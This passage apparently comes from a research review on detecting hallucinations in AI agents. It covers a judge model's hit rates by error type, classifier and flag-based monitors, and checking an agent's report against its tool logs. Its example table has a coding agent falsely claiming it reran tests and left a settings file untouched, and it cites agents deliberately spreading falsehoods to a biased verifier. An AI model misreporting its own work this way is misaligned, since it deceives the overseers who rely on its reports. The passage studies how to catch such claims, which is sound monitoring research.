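A judge model caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated runs but wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 clean ones, or about half. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.855, only slightly above the 0.812 it would have scored by flagging every run. The judge's prompt also included an expected answer to the task, an advantage it would lack in practice.

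How many errors it caught depended heavily on their type:

| Type of error | What the agent did | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skipped a required step or claimed one that never happened | 78 of 95 |
| Factual | Made a claim that the data contradicts | 50 of 65 |
| Scope | Acted outside its assigned role | 32 of 48 |
| Logical | Drew a conclusion that doesn't follow | 4 of 21 |
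| Referential | Referred to something absent from the earlier steps | 3 of 17 |

Badave and colleagues attribute the last two results to the need to connect several steps. The judge's instructions may have contributed to the low figure for referential errors. They described these errors as references to things that "do not exist", while the paper's definition covers anything absent from the earlier steps. If an agent quotes a reading from a real sensor it never consulted, the error meets only the paper's definition. The human labels for these types are also less certain than the table suggests, because only one person reviewed each run.

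Trained classifiers did worse. The best, an NLI model that compared each step with the history before it, had an AUROC of 0.689. The classifiers had only a few hundred trajectories to train on, which is very little for such varied tasks, so their scores are weak evidence against trained detectors in general.

A yes-or-no flag for whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.908. Runs without the flag contained hallucinations 94.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for runs with it. Badave and colleagues see this as a promising basis for monitoring agents while they work. But the testing software sets the flag only after the run ends, so it can't warn anyone during the run. Also, an evaluator who has just noticed an invented result is unlikely to call the reasoning justified, so the flag may mostly repeat the hallucination judgment rather than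 predict it independently.

Badave and colleagues left testing semantic entropy for later because they believed it requires access to the model's internals. But the count-based version needs only text, so researchers could test it on closed models too, once they had a rule for deciding which actions match. AgentHallu and the tests by Qiu and colleagues also covered only judge models. There is much less evidence about sample comparison on trajectories than on short answers.

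### Checking statements against the agent's own records

Agents make one kind of knowledge check much easier. The software that runs an agent can save every tool call, every output and every version of a file. A checker can then take each statement in the agent's report, find the record it depends on, and compare the two. Suppose a coding agent finishes a task and makes four statements:

| Statement | What the records show | Verdict |
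|---|---|---|
| "All 48 tests passed." | The test log lists 48 passes. | Supported |
| "I ran the tests after my last change." | The agent edited a file after the test run. | Contradicted |
| "I didn't touch the settings file." | The file differs from the version saved at the start. | Contradicted |
| "The login problem is fixed." | None of the tests covers logging in. | Not settled |

The first three verdicts don't require a language model. Ordinary code can count passes, compare times and detect changes to a file, and it gives the same result every time. A statement such as "the log shows no serious warnings" needs an NLI model or a judge, because deciding what counts as serious takes interpretation. The check has no search fees because the evidence is already on hand, and it can run when the agent reports a result instead of at every step.

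Checking an agent's claims against the record of its steps also works when the agent is consistently wrong. An agent might claim in all ten samples that it ran the tests after its last change, but the timestamps would still show that it hadn't. In the chiller case, a rule against reporting results from a tool that returned nothing would have stopped the false answer. The judge in the audit caught only 3 of 17 referential errors, but these should be among the easiest to find this way, because the checker can search the earlier steps for the result the agent mentions.

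Lin and colleagues describe methods for checking whether the calls an agent reports actually happened. They also note that code is unusual because so much of it can be checked by running it. A test or a type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data, gives evidence about what the program does that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

These checks mainly test whether the agent's statements are faithful to its records, which can themselves be wrong or incomplete. For example, a sensor may be faulty or a database out of date. The agent may also retrieve the wrong data. If the user asks about Chiller 6 but the agent downloads data for Chiller 9 and describes them accurately, every statement about the data will match the record. To catch this error, the checker needs the original request as well as the outputs.

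An agent that operates a computer through screenshots may misread a button and write down the wrong label. A checker that sees only the text will find that later steps agree with that label, so the record has to include the screenshot. Notes and summaries that the agent wrote earlier are evidence of what it believed. A checker that counts them as evidence about the world could accept a mistake because the agent had already written it down.

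The results also depend on how reliable the checker is. In Jamshidi's experiments with six agents, outside verification was the most effective single defence, lowering the average rate of false claims from 0.118 to 0.089. But when he biased the verifier towards accepting unsupported claims, the rate rose to 1.45 times its starting value. This was a larger increase than when one or two agents deliberately spread falsehoods. The other agents had no reason to doubt a claim that had passed the check.

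Some statements, such as conclusions drawn from correct facts, go beyond the records. Passing tests show that a program handled the tested cases, but not that it will handle every case its users bring. In the chiller example, the empty output proves only that the agents had no grounds for reporting anomalies. To learn whether the water flow was abnormal that week, somebody would have to get the detector working and run it again.
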